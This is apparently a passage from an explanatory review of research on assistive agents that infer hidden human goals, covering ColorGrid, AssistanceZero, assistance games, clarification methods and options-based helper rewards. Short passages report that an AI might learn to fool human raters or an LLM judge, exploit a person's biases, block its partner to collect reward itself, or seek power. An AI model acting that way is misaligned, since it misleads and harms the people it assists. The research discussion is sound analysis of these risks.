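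The results with a hidden goal fit this account. When the leader and the helper trained together, the agent that learned faster took the goal blocks near the other, leaving it few chances to learn from a positive reward. The researchers tried to prevent this by penalizing the agents for being within 10 steps of each other. The helper then explored while there was no penalty for collecting wrong blocks, but it stopped collecting blocks once that penalty began to rise.

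Changing the rewards early in training has helped other cooperative agents too. Shi and Liu (*CURO*, 2022) found that such agents can get stuck on poor joint behaviour when the task requires close coordination. They first trained the agents on versions of the task with different reward functions, then transferred the learned values and stored experience to the original task. This improved results with three learning algorithms.

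### Other possible causes

Rare feedback does not seem to have been the main problem, because the helper still performed poorly at R = 1 when the researchers added small rewards and penalties that blocks give off as an agent approaches. They suggest that exploration was still too heavily penalised on average. Two of the three colours give off penalties, the same imbalance as in the blocks themselves. A helper that can't tell the colours apart therefore gets more frequent feedback, but most of it still discourages going near a block.

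The changing goal doesn't seem to be the main cause either. The researchers compared switch probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 per step and found little difference in reward. They had expected that if the leader's goal never changed, the helper would learn to collect one fixed colour, which it could do without watching the leader.

This comparison did not test the usual 2% chance per step that the goal changes. When the chance is 25%, the goal lasts only four steps on average, so a clue from the leader may be out of date before the helper reaches a block. A helper whose goal never changed therefore did little better than one whose leader gave it almost no useful information. This is good evidence that a stable goal alone isn't enough, but it doesn't measure how much difficulty the 2% rate adds.

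The researchers also tried a warm start, training both agents for 80 million steps with the goal visible, then hiding it from the helper and continuing training. These agents scored better than ones with a newly initialized helper under both penalty schedules tested. Part of the original difficulty may therefore have been learning to move and collect at all. But the score covers both agents, so the improvement doesn't show that the helper became better at inferring the goal.

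Agents can learn to use another's behaviour even when guessing earns a negative reward on average. Bhoopchand and colleagues also used rewards of +1 and −1, in tasks where a random order of goals was more likely to be wrong than right. Their agents avoided the goals altogether when trained without an expert, but learned to follow an expert when trained with the full method.

Those agents had an easier start because the goals stayed in place after the expert visited them, so an agent could earn reward just by following close behind. In *ColorGrid*, a block disappears when the leader collects it, so a helper that follows the leader's path finds only empty cells. The helper has to work out which colour the leader wants and go to a different block of that colour, without earning any reward for copying the leader in the meantime.

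### How far the result extends

There is good evidence that ordinary PPO can fail at this task, but the evidence doesn't extend much further. The researchers tested only one learning algorithm, independent PPO, in which each agent trains its own network and treats the other agent as part of the environment. The comparison of the three reward settings used a single random seed for the trained agents, so another training run might have behaved differently. The researchers describe the work as exploratory and chose to try many variations instead of repeating a few. All the leaders were programs rather than people. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a PPO helper also failed in a much larger task in Minecraft.

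The best scores came from agents that could see the goal, and the helper in the main experiment had neither annealing nor the auxiliary loss. The paper gives no score for a helper that has both remedies, cannot see the goal, and works beside a fixed expert leader, which would be the most direct test of whether the remedies are enough.

The researchers suggest several other approaches. One is to train the helper to imitate the hand-written rule before reinforcement learning. It would then choose the right colour most of the time from the start, well above the break-even probability of 1/2. Another is to reward the helper only for what its own actions add, by subtracting the value of the leader's action from the value of both agents' actions together. A third is to use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the leader's current goal explicitly.

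No published work appears to have solved or extended the benchmark as of December 2026. The closest recent work, *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), uses explicit inference in a different setting. Its robot helps a person cook one of 30 known recipes and has to detect if the person switches to another. The robot sees every action and the full state of the kitchen. It doesn't learn from reward, so it avoids the problem of exploration that lowers reward during training.

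The robot keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, each of which might still be relevant to the current recipe. If no subset fits any known way of making a recipe, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then looks for earlier actions that fit the new goal, starting with those common to many recipes. For example, if a person making a berry smoothie puts yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, the robot can infer a switch to a fruit parfait and still treat the berries as useful.

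The robot also tries to make the person's next action informative. The two take turns, and no one can repeat an action. The robot does steps that many recipes share, which leaves the person with steps that belong to only a few.

Ghose and colleagues tested all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes with simulated people who either acted perfectly or made a mistake on 10% of steps. After the goal changed, the robot settled on the new recipe sooner than an existing Bayesian method did, and the robot and person wasted fewer steps. They tested a physical robot only in a small demonstration, with one of the researchers playing the person. The method needs a list of possible goals and many examples of how to achieve each one. It also doesn't allow either agent to wait, so the robot can't pause when it is unsure what the person wants.

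## AssistanceZero: separating prediction from action in Minecraft

The PPO helper in *ColorGrid* had to learn to infer the goal and act on it at the same time, from a single noisy reward. AssistanceZero, an algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues published in 2025, separates the two jobs. A neural network learns to predict the leader's goal and next action, and a planner uses the predictions to choose the helper's actions. The researchers tested it in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, first with simulated leaders and then with 16 people.

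### From hidden goals to assistance games

*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) introduced the *hidden-goal MDP*. A Markov decision process (MDP) formally describes an environment with states, actions and rewards. In the hidden-goal version, the leader has one goal from a finite set and takes turns with the helper, which can observe everything except the goal. The environment's description includes the leader's policy, which doesn't have to be good.

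*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) proved that finding the helper's best policy is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable result, so an efficient method that works in every case is very unlikely to exist. But the proof relies on a leader whose actions reveal almost nothing about its goal until it is too late to help. The problem is much easier if the leader is competent and loses nothing by ignoring unhelpful actions. A helper that looks only one step ahead then does nearly as well as one that knows the goal, and its shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals.

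In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated the leader as a player too. Both players receive the same reward, but only the leader knows the parameters that determine it. This gives the leader a reason to teach and the helper a reason to learn, although the designer doesn't directly reward teaching or learning. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out, the leader may accept a lower reward if that gives the helper more information.

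Researchers now call both models assistance games. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the game consists of:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, which encode the goal;
- a probability distribution from which the game draws the first state and θ;
- transition probabilities T(s′|s, a_H, a_R), where a_H is the leader's action and a_R the helper's;
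- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive, and a discount factor γ.

The leader's policy π_H(a_H|s, θ) depends on the goal, while the helper's policy depends only on the history of states and actions. Together the two policies should maximize the expected total discounted reward.

If the leader's policy is fixed, the helper no longer faces a second player. For each goal, the probability of the next state depends only on what the helper does:

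P(s′|s, a_R, θ) = Σ π_H(a_H|s, θ) T(s′|s, a_H, a_R)

The sum runs over the leader's actions. In the two-door room, the leader becomes a part of the environment that moves up 88% of the time if the hidden goal is the upper door and 12% of the time if it is the lower one. The result is a partially observable MDP (POMDP) in which θ is the unobserved part of the state and the leader's actions are evidence about it. The best policy in this POMDP is a *best response* to the leader. It is optimal for that particular leader but may do badly with one who behaves differently.

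### The argument against training on ratings

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this rewards a response that fools the rater as much as one that helps, and that rating one response at a time discourages the assistant from asking questions that would help later. They also criticize autocomplete tools for predicting what the user would do next, because a good partner often does a different task that needs doing.

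In an assistance game, reward depends on the leader's actual goal, not on the leader's opinion of the helper, so deceiving the leader does not in itself earn the helper any reward. Asking a question is worthwhile whenever the answer lets the helper gain more reward later than it loses by asking.

The point about deception holds only if the designer can calculate the true reward during training, as in a simulator. For a chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having a second language model judge whether the assistant completed a task, using a task description that the assistant can't see. The assistant might then learn to fool the judge, though they expect an equally capable judge to be harder to fool than a person.

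The experiments include no helper trained with RLHF, so they don't show how AssistanceZero compares with one. More than half of a helper's actions in Minecraft are movements, and a rater would struggle to judge whether a step left was better than a step up. The researchers instead compared AssistanceZero with supervised fine-tuning, the stage before human ratings in RLHF.

### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

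The environment is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each cell contains one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any moment. The goal is a house from a collection that people built in an earlier study. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far more than in earlier assistance games.

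The reward is the decrease in *edit distance*, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current grid into the goal. If the house needs 50 more actions and the helper places a correct block, the distance falls to 49 and both players receive a reward of 1. If the helper places a wrong block instead, the distance rises to 51 and both receive a reward of −1.

With so many possible goals, a helper has to start work before it has identified the right one. It can do this because early steps like digging out a foundation require little knowledge of the house, although adding the final decorations requires a lot. Houses also have regular structure, so one corner of a roof is evidence about the rest.

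The helper observes the whole grid, including which player last changed each block, but not the goal. It trains on the true shared reward. For training, the researchers assume that the leader behaves like a chosen simulated person and wants the same house throughout an episode. They measured how much of the house the pair completed, how many blocks the leader placed or broke, and what share of the house the helper built. They tested every helper on houses it had not seen in training.

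### Why PPO built almost nothing

For the first comparison, the leader was a network that imitated recorded human players. The results are averages over 1,000 houses.

| Helper | House completed | Leader's place and break actions | Share built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
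| … with an added block-placing loss | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search in use | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Neither sparse reward nor the difficulty of building explains PPO's failure. Every block a player places or breaks can change the reward, and PPO completed 96% of a house within five minutes when it could see the goal and built alone. In *ColorGrid*, by contrast, PPO agents failed even when they could see the goal, unless the penalty started low.

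The hidden goal creates the same break-even problem as in *ColorGrid*, and an untrained helper is almost always below the 50% threshold. Laidlaw and colleagues report that PPO's clearest signal early in training is that placing and breaking blocks tends to be wrong, so it learns to do little or nothing.

The reward signal is also noisy. If the helper places a correct block while the leader makes a mistake, the shared reward for that step is zero. A block that seemed likely to be correct may turn out to be wrong. The total reward that PPO tries to increase depends on hundreds of later actions by both players.

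Rewarding the helper only for its own blocks removes some of this noise, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it changes the problem. The helper could earn more reward by stopping the leader from building and placing those blocks itself. The block-placing loss compares the type of each block the helper places with the type that belongs there.

Adding an auxiliary loss for predicting the whole house did not help PPO. In a sweep of 21 variants, adding this loss to the best one reduced the helper's share from 7.2% to 2.8%. A network can thus be trained to predict the goal and still fail to learn how to act on its predictions, at least when the reward is this noisy.

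### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. AlphaZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible sequences of moves, concentrates on the promising ones and averages the results. The search requires the outcome and reward of each move. But in an assistance game, the next state depends on what the leader does, and the reward depends on a goal the helper can't see.

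The network therefore has four outputs, or *heads*, all based on the history so far. As in AlphaZero, one head suggests actions for the helper and another estimates the value of the current position. AssistanceZero adds one head that gives the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house, and another that gives the probability of each action the leader might take next.

Each simulation in the search goes as follows:

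1. At the current history h, the program picks the helper action a with the highest value of Q(h,a) + c π(a|h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h,a)). Here Q is the average result of a in earlier simulations, π is the network's suggestion, N(h,a) counts how often the search has tried a, N(h) counts all its tries from h, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the network suggests but the search has seldom tried.
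2. It draws an action for the leader from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the next state from the rules of the game and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted block types.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that the search has not visited. There the network makes new predictions, and the program uses the estimated value to update Q for every action along the way.

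Suppose the network gives a cell a 60% chance of being stone in the finished house and a 40% chance of being air. Placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which favors placing it. At 40% stone and 60% air, the expected reward is −0.2. A PPO helper has to learn from rewards when to place a block, whereas AssistanceZero calculates this from the prediction. The search can also compare placing the block now with waiting, because it simulates what the leader might do next and how that would change the prediction.

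The helper can estimate the immediate reward from ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, because the edit distance is a sum over cells. It therefore doesn't need a separate probability for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

During training, the helper runs 100 simulations before each move. The suggestion head learns to match the search's choices, and the value head learns to predict the reward that followed. The other two heads learn from the true house and the leader's actual next action, so this helper doesn't learn from the leader's choices alone either.

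The goal head tended to fit the latest houses too closely, so an extra loss term penalizes it for moving away from its earlier predictions. Without this penalty, the helper's share of the building fell from 25.2% to 18.1% in a smaller test, and without memory it fell to about zero.

After training, the helper did just as well when it followed the suggestion head without any search, so extra computation when it acts doesn't explain its advantage. By then, the network had already learned to imitate the planner. Under the published settings, AssistanceZero also trained for more steps than PPO, about 8.2 million against 4.9 million, but more steps probably wouldn't have closed the gap because PPO tended to stop building.

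### Choosing a simulated person

How well a best-response assistant performs depends on the human model it responds to, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two were trained to build a visible house by maximizing reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero, and the PPO model approximates a Boltzmann-rational person. Three used *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict a recorded person's next action. The recordings covered 18 games by five people, half played alone and half with an experienced player helping. The last three used piKL, which starts from a cloned network and runs a tree search to find actions that are both human-like and rewarding.

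The table compares four of the models with people building alone. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better.

| Model | Cross-entropy | House completed after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning, all recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
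| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the model typically gave a probability of about 15% to the action the person took, while 12.23 means a probability of about 1 in 200,000. The reward-maximizing models were unrealistically fast and efficient. The cloned model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The piKL model came close to people on both measures, partly because the researchers tuned how strongly it pursues reward.

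They then trained a helper with each of the eight models and tested each helper with all eight. The piKL models produced the best helpers overall, and PPO and AlphaZero the worst. A helper trained with a near-optimal leader thus learns to interpret behaviour that other leaders don't show. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the choice of model matters, though all the leaders were programs.

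With the chosen piKL model as leader, AssistanceZero reduced the leader's actions from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house. A helper trained to predict human building without seeing the goal, as a code-completion tool does, built 2.3%. Fine-tuning it on recordings of the experienced human helper raised this only to 2.9%, even after a search over 540 combinations of training settings. Only nine games included a human helper, so the fine-tuned version had little to imitate.

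### The study with people

Sixteen participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once each with the fine-tuned helper, AssistanceZero and an expert human, in an order that varied between participants. They didn't know which helper they had. A transparent blueprint showed them the goal, which the helpers couldn't see.

People needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned helper and 4.0 for the human expert. The 90% margins were between 0.3 and 0.5, so AssistanceZero was clearly better than the fine-tuned helper and probably worse than the expert.

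Participants particularly liked how the helper responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Nobody had programmed this response. Breaking a block is evidence of how high the person wants the wall, and the network had learned that the cells along the top of a wall tend to be either all filled or all empty.

The study is good evidence that a helper trained with a simulated person can be useful to real people, even when the simulation is based on only 18 recorded games. But the researchers assigned the goals, which stayed fixed and were always visible to the participant. People who are still deciding what to build would give the helper less consistent evidence of what they want.

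The household study with *MindZero* tests the value of prediction more directly, because it changed only the part of the helper that infers the goal. The small model gave a 2.6% speedup before training and 19.7% after, while Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model, gave 23.4%. With a planner already in place, better inference accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

### Leaders who act to be understood

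The piKL leader plans as if the helper will do nothing, so it doesn't deliberately choose actions that are easy to interpret. People often do choose such actions, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac, examines what a helper loses by ignoring this.

In one example, two players have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the leader going first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

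Suppose the leader wants A, but the helper initially gives A a probability of only 20%. The leader puts a block at the side. A *literal* helper assumes that the leader acts as if alone, so it expects this move with certainty if the goal is A and with probability 1/2 if the goal is B. This raises its probability for A to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%, so it still considers B more likely and puts its block on top. If the leader had started on top, the helper would have been sure of B and put its block at the side. They therefore build B whichever move the leader makes. This happens whenever the initial probability of A is below 1/3, however rational the leader is.

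A *pedagogic* leader considers how the literal helper would react. If the leader wants B, it puts its block on top rather than at the side, because only the top placement removes all doubt. A *pragmatic* helper expects this, so when it sees a block at the side, it concludes that the leader wants A. If the leader is perfectly rational, the helper's probability for A rises to 100% after one move.

Signaling doesn't reduce the reward here because both of the leader's moves are equally good for B. Lazarski and Fisac proved that when every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint policy. Computing that policy takes no longer than planning with a known goal. Many tasks don't meet these conditions, and people are not perfectly rational. If the helper's rationality parameter is 1, the paper's formulas imply that a leader with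 β = 5 would raise the probability of A from 20% to 71%. A leader with β = 1 would raise it only to 31%, which is not enough to change what the helper does.

A pragmatic helper can also see a message in an action that wasn't meant to send one. A leader that wants B but acts as if it were alone puts its block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic helper then builds the wrong shape. When B is the goal in 80% of games, this helper fails in 40% of all games, compared with 20% for the literal helper. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic helper at least responds to the leader's actions, which gives the leader a way to control the result. This is an advantage if the leader discovers the convention. They tested the method only in this block example, by calculation and without human participants.

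Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a more general reason to agree on signals in advance. If the players in their repeated game start with a shared code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, they need about four times as many rounds to halve the average shortfall, rather than 16 times as many. But *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* cautions that people may find it easier to do a task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, because teaching also requires them to think about how the robot learns.

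### Advising instead of acting

A helper that is unsure of the goal can also leave the decision to the leader. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) proposed a helper that only makes suggestions of the form "have you considered doing this?" The helper observes the environment and the leader's responses to its advice, infers the leader's reward, and plans to maximize it. It also infers the leader's biases, because a biased leader may reject good advice.

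The method assumes that the leader first chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule, then switches to the suggested action with a probability that depends on the difference in value between the two. With a rationality parameter of 1 for the second choice, the leader accepts advice worth 2 more than its own choice 88% of the time, and advice worth 2 less 12% of the time. Bad advice therefore does little harm, unlike a bad action by the helper, which takes effect immediately.

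In one simulation, the leader managed stocks of three products for 50 steps and tended to overestimate or underestimate demand. The researchers measured its total discounted reward over 20 runs.

| Type of help | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Helper acts, but can hand control back to the leader | 163.1 |
| Helper watches, infers the reward, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Helper advises or acts | 175.0 |
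| Helper only advises | 185.5 |
| Helper acts, knowing the true reward | 187.6 |

Advice alone worked nearly as well as a helper that knew the reward, but it requires effort from the leader, who still has to take every action. When the leader could take only a few actions, it worked best to let the helper act on its prior beliefs from the start.

In the other simulation, the leader chose which of 100 sights to visit in a day. About half of the leaders refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Advice beat every method that relied on the helper acting, but only after 18 interactions. A helper that could both advise and change the plan directly was ahead after eight, partly because it could add distant sights that the leader would not have considered. This is useful if the refusal is a bias, but it overrules the leader's preference if they simply dislike walking.

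These results depend on leaders usually recognizing bad advice, an assumption De Peuter and Kaski built into both the simulated leaders and the helper's model of them. They acknowledge that some biases could lead people to follow bad advice, and that a helper with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes another assistant that infers a person's cognitive limits while helping. It is penalized for each intervention, which discourages unnecessary help.

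A helper that does act can still allow for its uncertainty about the goal. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), compared two such helpers in a grid world with doors, keys and gems. The first chose the action with the best expected result across all the likely goals, and the second pursued a goal picked at random in proportion to its probability. When the fastest route to one goal would have made another unreachable, the first helper kept both within reach. The first helper failed in the one problem where the inferred goals were wrong, while the second sometimes did the right thing by luck.

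### Language-model assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed extending assistance games to chatbots. Messages would be the actions, hidden task descriptions would be the goals, and a language model would play the user during training. Two later projects use the same framework but infer goals during the conversation instead of training the assistant through the game.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal is fixed and comes from a known list. Someone shopping for a cake may start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to "vanilla cake for 12" and later add "no dairy". The paper's assistant keeps a changing set of goals in ordinary language. A language model proposes and removes goals, and comparisons between pairs of goal sets determine which are most likely. The assistant acts on the likely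 ones and can ask about the others. In shopping, household and coding tasks, it matched users' intentions better than assistants that didn't track goals explicitly. Users can also read its list of goals to see what it has misunderstood.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the choice between asking and acting. The paper fixes a model of the user, which gives a POMDP as before, and approximates its solution by looking one step ahead. In its method, REVOIR, a language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden of asking.

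Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. A correct response is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1 for the inconvenience to the user. If the assistant gets only one attempt, acting now is worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 0.9, so it should ask. If the user can correct a mistake afterwards, acting now is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so it should act without asking. The calculation changes if the wrong action does damage that a correction can't undo.

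The researchers tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. An assistant that the benchmark's designers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked.

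On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers. Ordinary reasoning models seldom asked for clarification, and asked even less when they had more time to reason. They seemed to spend that time improving their answer to one interpretation of the question rather than considering whether that interpretation was right.

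A language model simulated the user in all these tests, and REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from this simulated user. Human annotators checked the simulated user's decisions to accept or reject answers to the factual questions and agreed with 72 of 89.

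## Rewarding a helper for the options it leaves open

AssistanceZero, MindZero and REVOIR all estimate what the leader wants before they help. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021; published at ICLR 2022) trains a helper without this estimate. The helper earns reward when the leader can reach many different future states, whatever the leader intends to do with them. It might open a door for the leader or keep others from interfering with the leader.

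The helper observes both agents' positions and the state of the environment, such as whether a door is open. It learns from a measure of the leader's options instead of from the leader's reward. The method assumes that the leader is Boltzmann-rational, that its policy stays fixed while the helper learns, and that it benefits from having more options. The researchers measured success by how well the leader did at its own task, which the helper was not told.

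### Why options should help

The argument starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Money is the usual example. Being able to reach many places is another, since an agent locked in a closet can do little to achieve most goals. If this holds for the leader, unlocking the closet probably helps it, even if the helper has no idea what the leader will do next.

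Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of this idea on a mathematical footing. They defined an agent's power in state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

where V*(s) is the value of s under the best policy for a reward function R, and the average runs over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

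In the main example, an agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right. Each room has two inner states. The agent can stay in either state on the right, but in only one on the left. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An inner state on the right has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two. With γ = 0.9, the inner state on the left where the agent can stay has a power of about 0.59.

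By the same calculation, an agent that can move freely among k states and stay in any of them has a power of k/(k + 1). Going from one state to two adds 0.17, while going from ten to eleven adds less than 0.01. An extra option therefore matters much more to a leader who is stuck than to one who already has many.

The theorem most relevant to helping compares two actions available to an agent. Suppose the possible futures after the first action include a copy of those after the second, with the states relabelled, and the agent can't reach either set of futures by a third action. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. Turner and colleagues count these by taking any one reward function and shuffling which states carry which rewards. For example, suppose one door leads to a closet with one state, another leads to a hall with three, and exactly one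 of the four states carries a reward. The hall is the better choice for three of the four possible placements of the reward.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

In the fourth placement, the leader wants something in the closet. The theorem counts every shuffle equally, but people's goals are not shuffled at random, and Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some may be more likely than others. If nine leaders in ten come for the medicine in the closet, a helper that favours the hall will usually be wrong.

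The theorem is also limited to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and most real tasks meet neither condition. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory to learned policies. The theorem also requires one set of futures to contain a copy of the other, which is hard to satisfy, although a related theorem for agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time applies more widely. In some environments, seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so a state can have high power by being much better for a few goals even when another state is slightly better for most.

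Another gap is that the theorem is about an agent deciding where to go itself, while a helper decides for someone else. This gap is harmless when the helper adds options and takes none away, such as by opening a door with no downside for anyone. The best result available to the leader then can't get worse under any reward function, because the leader can ignore the new options. This follows from the definition of an optimal policy and doesn't require a theorem about shuffles.

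The harder cases are trades, where the helper gives the leader some options but removes others. For these, the theorem guarantees at best that the leader benefits under a majority of goals. A leader who makes mistakes may not even benefit from gaining options without losing any, as in the example of Alice and her doughnut shop.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to counting options at all. Thorstad is criticising the argument that AI systems will seek power over people, but the example also works against rewarding a helper for the options it leaves open. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state at the fork with "Dreamland", a large network of states that all lead to one another and never lead out. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything in either room, so most reward functions favour going in. But its states might differ only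 in how many sheep the agent has counted. An agent that notices this will treat Dreamland much like being shut down, so the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

The helper's version of Dreamland is a big empty hall. A helper rewarded for the options it leaves open will prefer fifty empty cells to one cell with the medicine in it, unless someone tells it which differences between states matter. Turner's shuffles don't solve this, because they treat every state as equally likely to hold something the leader wants.

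Thorstad also points out that we can learn little about any particular agent from shuffling rewards. In one example, the shutdown state is worth 3, the inner states on the left are worth 2 each and those on the right are worth 1 each, so the agent wants to shut down. Swapping rewards between states produces other agents that would rather go left or right, but this one still acts on its own values. A helper usually has one leader with one set of values, so the fact that most shuffled leaders would like the hall gives it only a reasonable starting guess.

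The options reward does avoid one of Thorstad's criticisms. He distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help most people reach their goals, for example, but most people don't rob banks to get it. Franzmeyer's argument relies only on the first claim, because the leader can benefit from options a helper provides without seeking them itself.

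### Three ways to measure options

Franzmeyer and colleagues proposed three measures of options: discrete choice, entropic choice and immediate choice. Each requires less computation than the one before, and all three are based on the leader's policy.

The first is the number of different states the leader might be in after n steps, where n is the *horizon*. A state the leader would reach once in a thousand tries counts as much as one it would reach half the time. This count is impractical in a large environment and has no useful meaning in a continuous one.

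The second is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps:

H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability that the leader is in state s after n steps, and the sum runs over all the states it can reach. Entropy measures, in bits, how hard the leader's future position is to predict. It is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states, and reaches that maximum only when all of them are equally likely. A program can estimate the entropy by simulating the leader many times.

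The third measure is the entropy of the leader's next action. If every action leads to a different state, this equals the second measure with a horizon of one step. It requires no simulation, because the program can read the action probabilities from the leader's policy.

Suppose the leader stands on open floor and is equally likely to move in any of four directions. Each move has probability 1/4 and contributes 1/4 × 2 bits, so the entropy of the next action is 2 bits. If the leader has only one possible move, the entropy is 0. The table extends the example to two steps and adds a corridor, where the leader is equally likely to go either way.

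| Leader's position | States after two steps | Entropy of state after two steps | Entropy of next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 9 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Corridor | 3 | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| One forced move each step | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The three measures agree on the order here. They also broadly agreed when Franzmeyer and colleagues mapped them over a small grid world with a leader that moved at random. Open areas scored high and a dead end scored lowest. The next-action measure was the most local of the three, since it only reflects what is within one step.

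When the helper is in the same environment as the leader, the state also includes the helper's position. Suppose the leader is stuck and the helper is on open floor. If the helper moves at random, the next state has 2 bits of entropy, all from the helper. A helper rewarded for this entropy could earn reward just by wandering around.

The remedy is to condition the entropy on the helper's own actions over the same n steps:

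H(state | helper's actions) = H(state and helper's actions together) − H(helper's actions)

In the example, both terms on the right are 2 bits, so the reward is zero, as it should be for a leader that can't move. If the leader had two equally likely moves, the first term would be 3 bits and the reward 1 bit. Conditioning removes the credit for the helper's own variety but keeps the credit for the helper's effect on the leader, whose entropy still rises when the helper steps aside and frees a corridor.

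The helper then learns a policy that maximizes the discounted sum of the chosen measure over time. The designer has two settings that are easy to confuse. The horizon n sets how far ahead the program looks when it measures the leader's options at one moment. The discount factor γ sets how heavily the helper weights the leader's options at later moments.

### The door and the dead end

The first tests took place in a small grid world with a leader that had already learned to go to an apple. The leader and the helper both learned by Q-learning. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7, and recorded whether the leader got the apple.

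In the door test, a closed door separates the leader from the apple. The door opens only while the helper stands on a switch, which the leader can't operate. The helper opened the door when the horizon was long and the discount factor was high. With a short horizon and a low discount factor, it did nothing useful and the leader never reached the apple.

Simple arithmetic suggests why the horizon and the discount factor both matter. With a horizon of one step, opening the door changes the measure only once the leader is right next to it, whereas with a horizon of 12, the measure includes the cells on the far side as soon as the door opens. The discount factor matters because the helper has to walk to the switch first. If the walk takes five steps, the resulting increase in the leader's options keeps 17% of its weight with γ = 0.7, but only 0.001% with γ = 0.1.

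In the dead-end test, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a narrow passage. The leader needs no help, so the helper only has to stay out of the way. With a high discount factor, the helper did so when its horizon was long, but when its horizon was short it stood at the entrance to the passage and kept the leader out.

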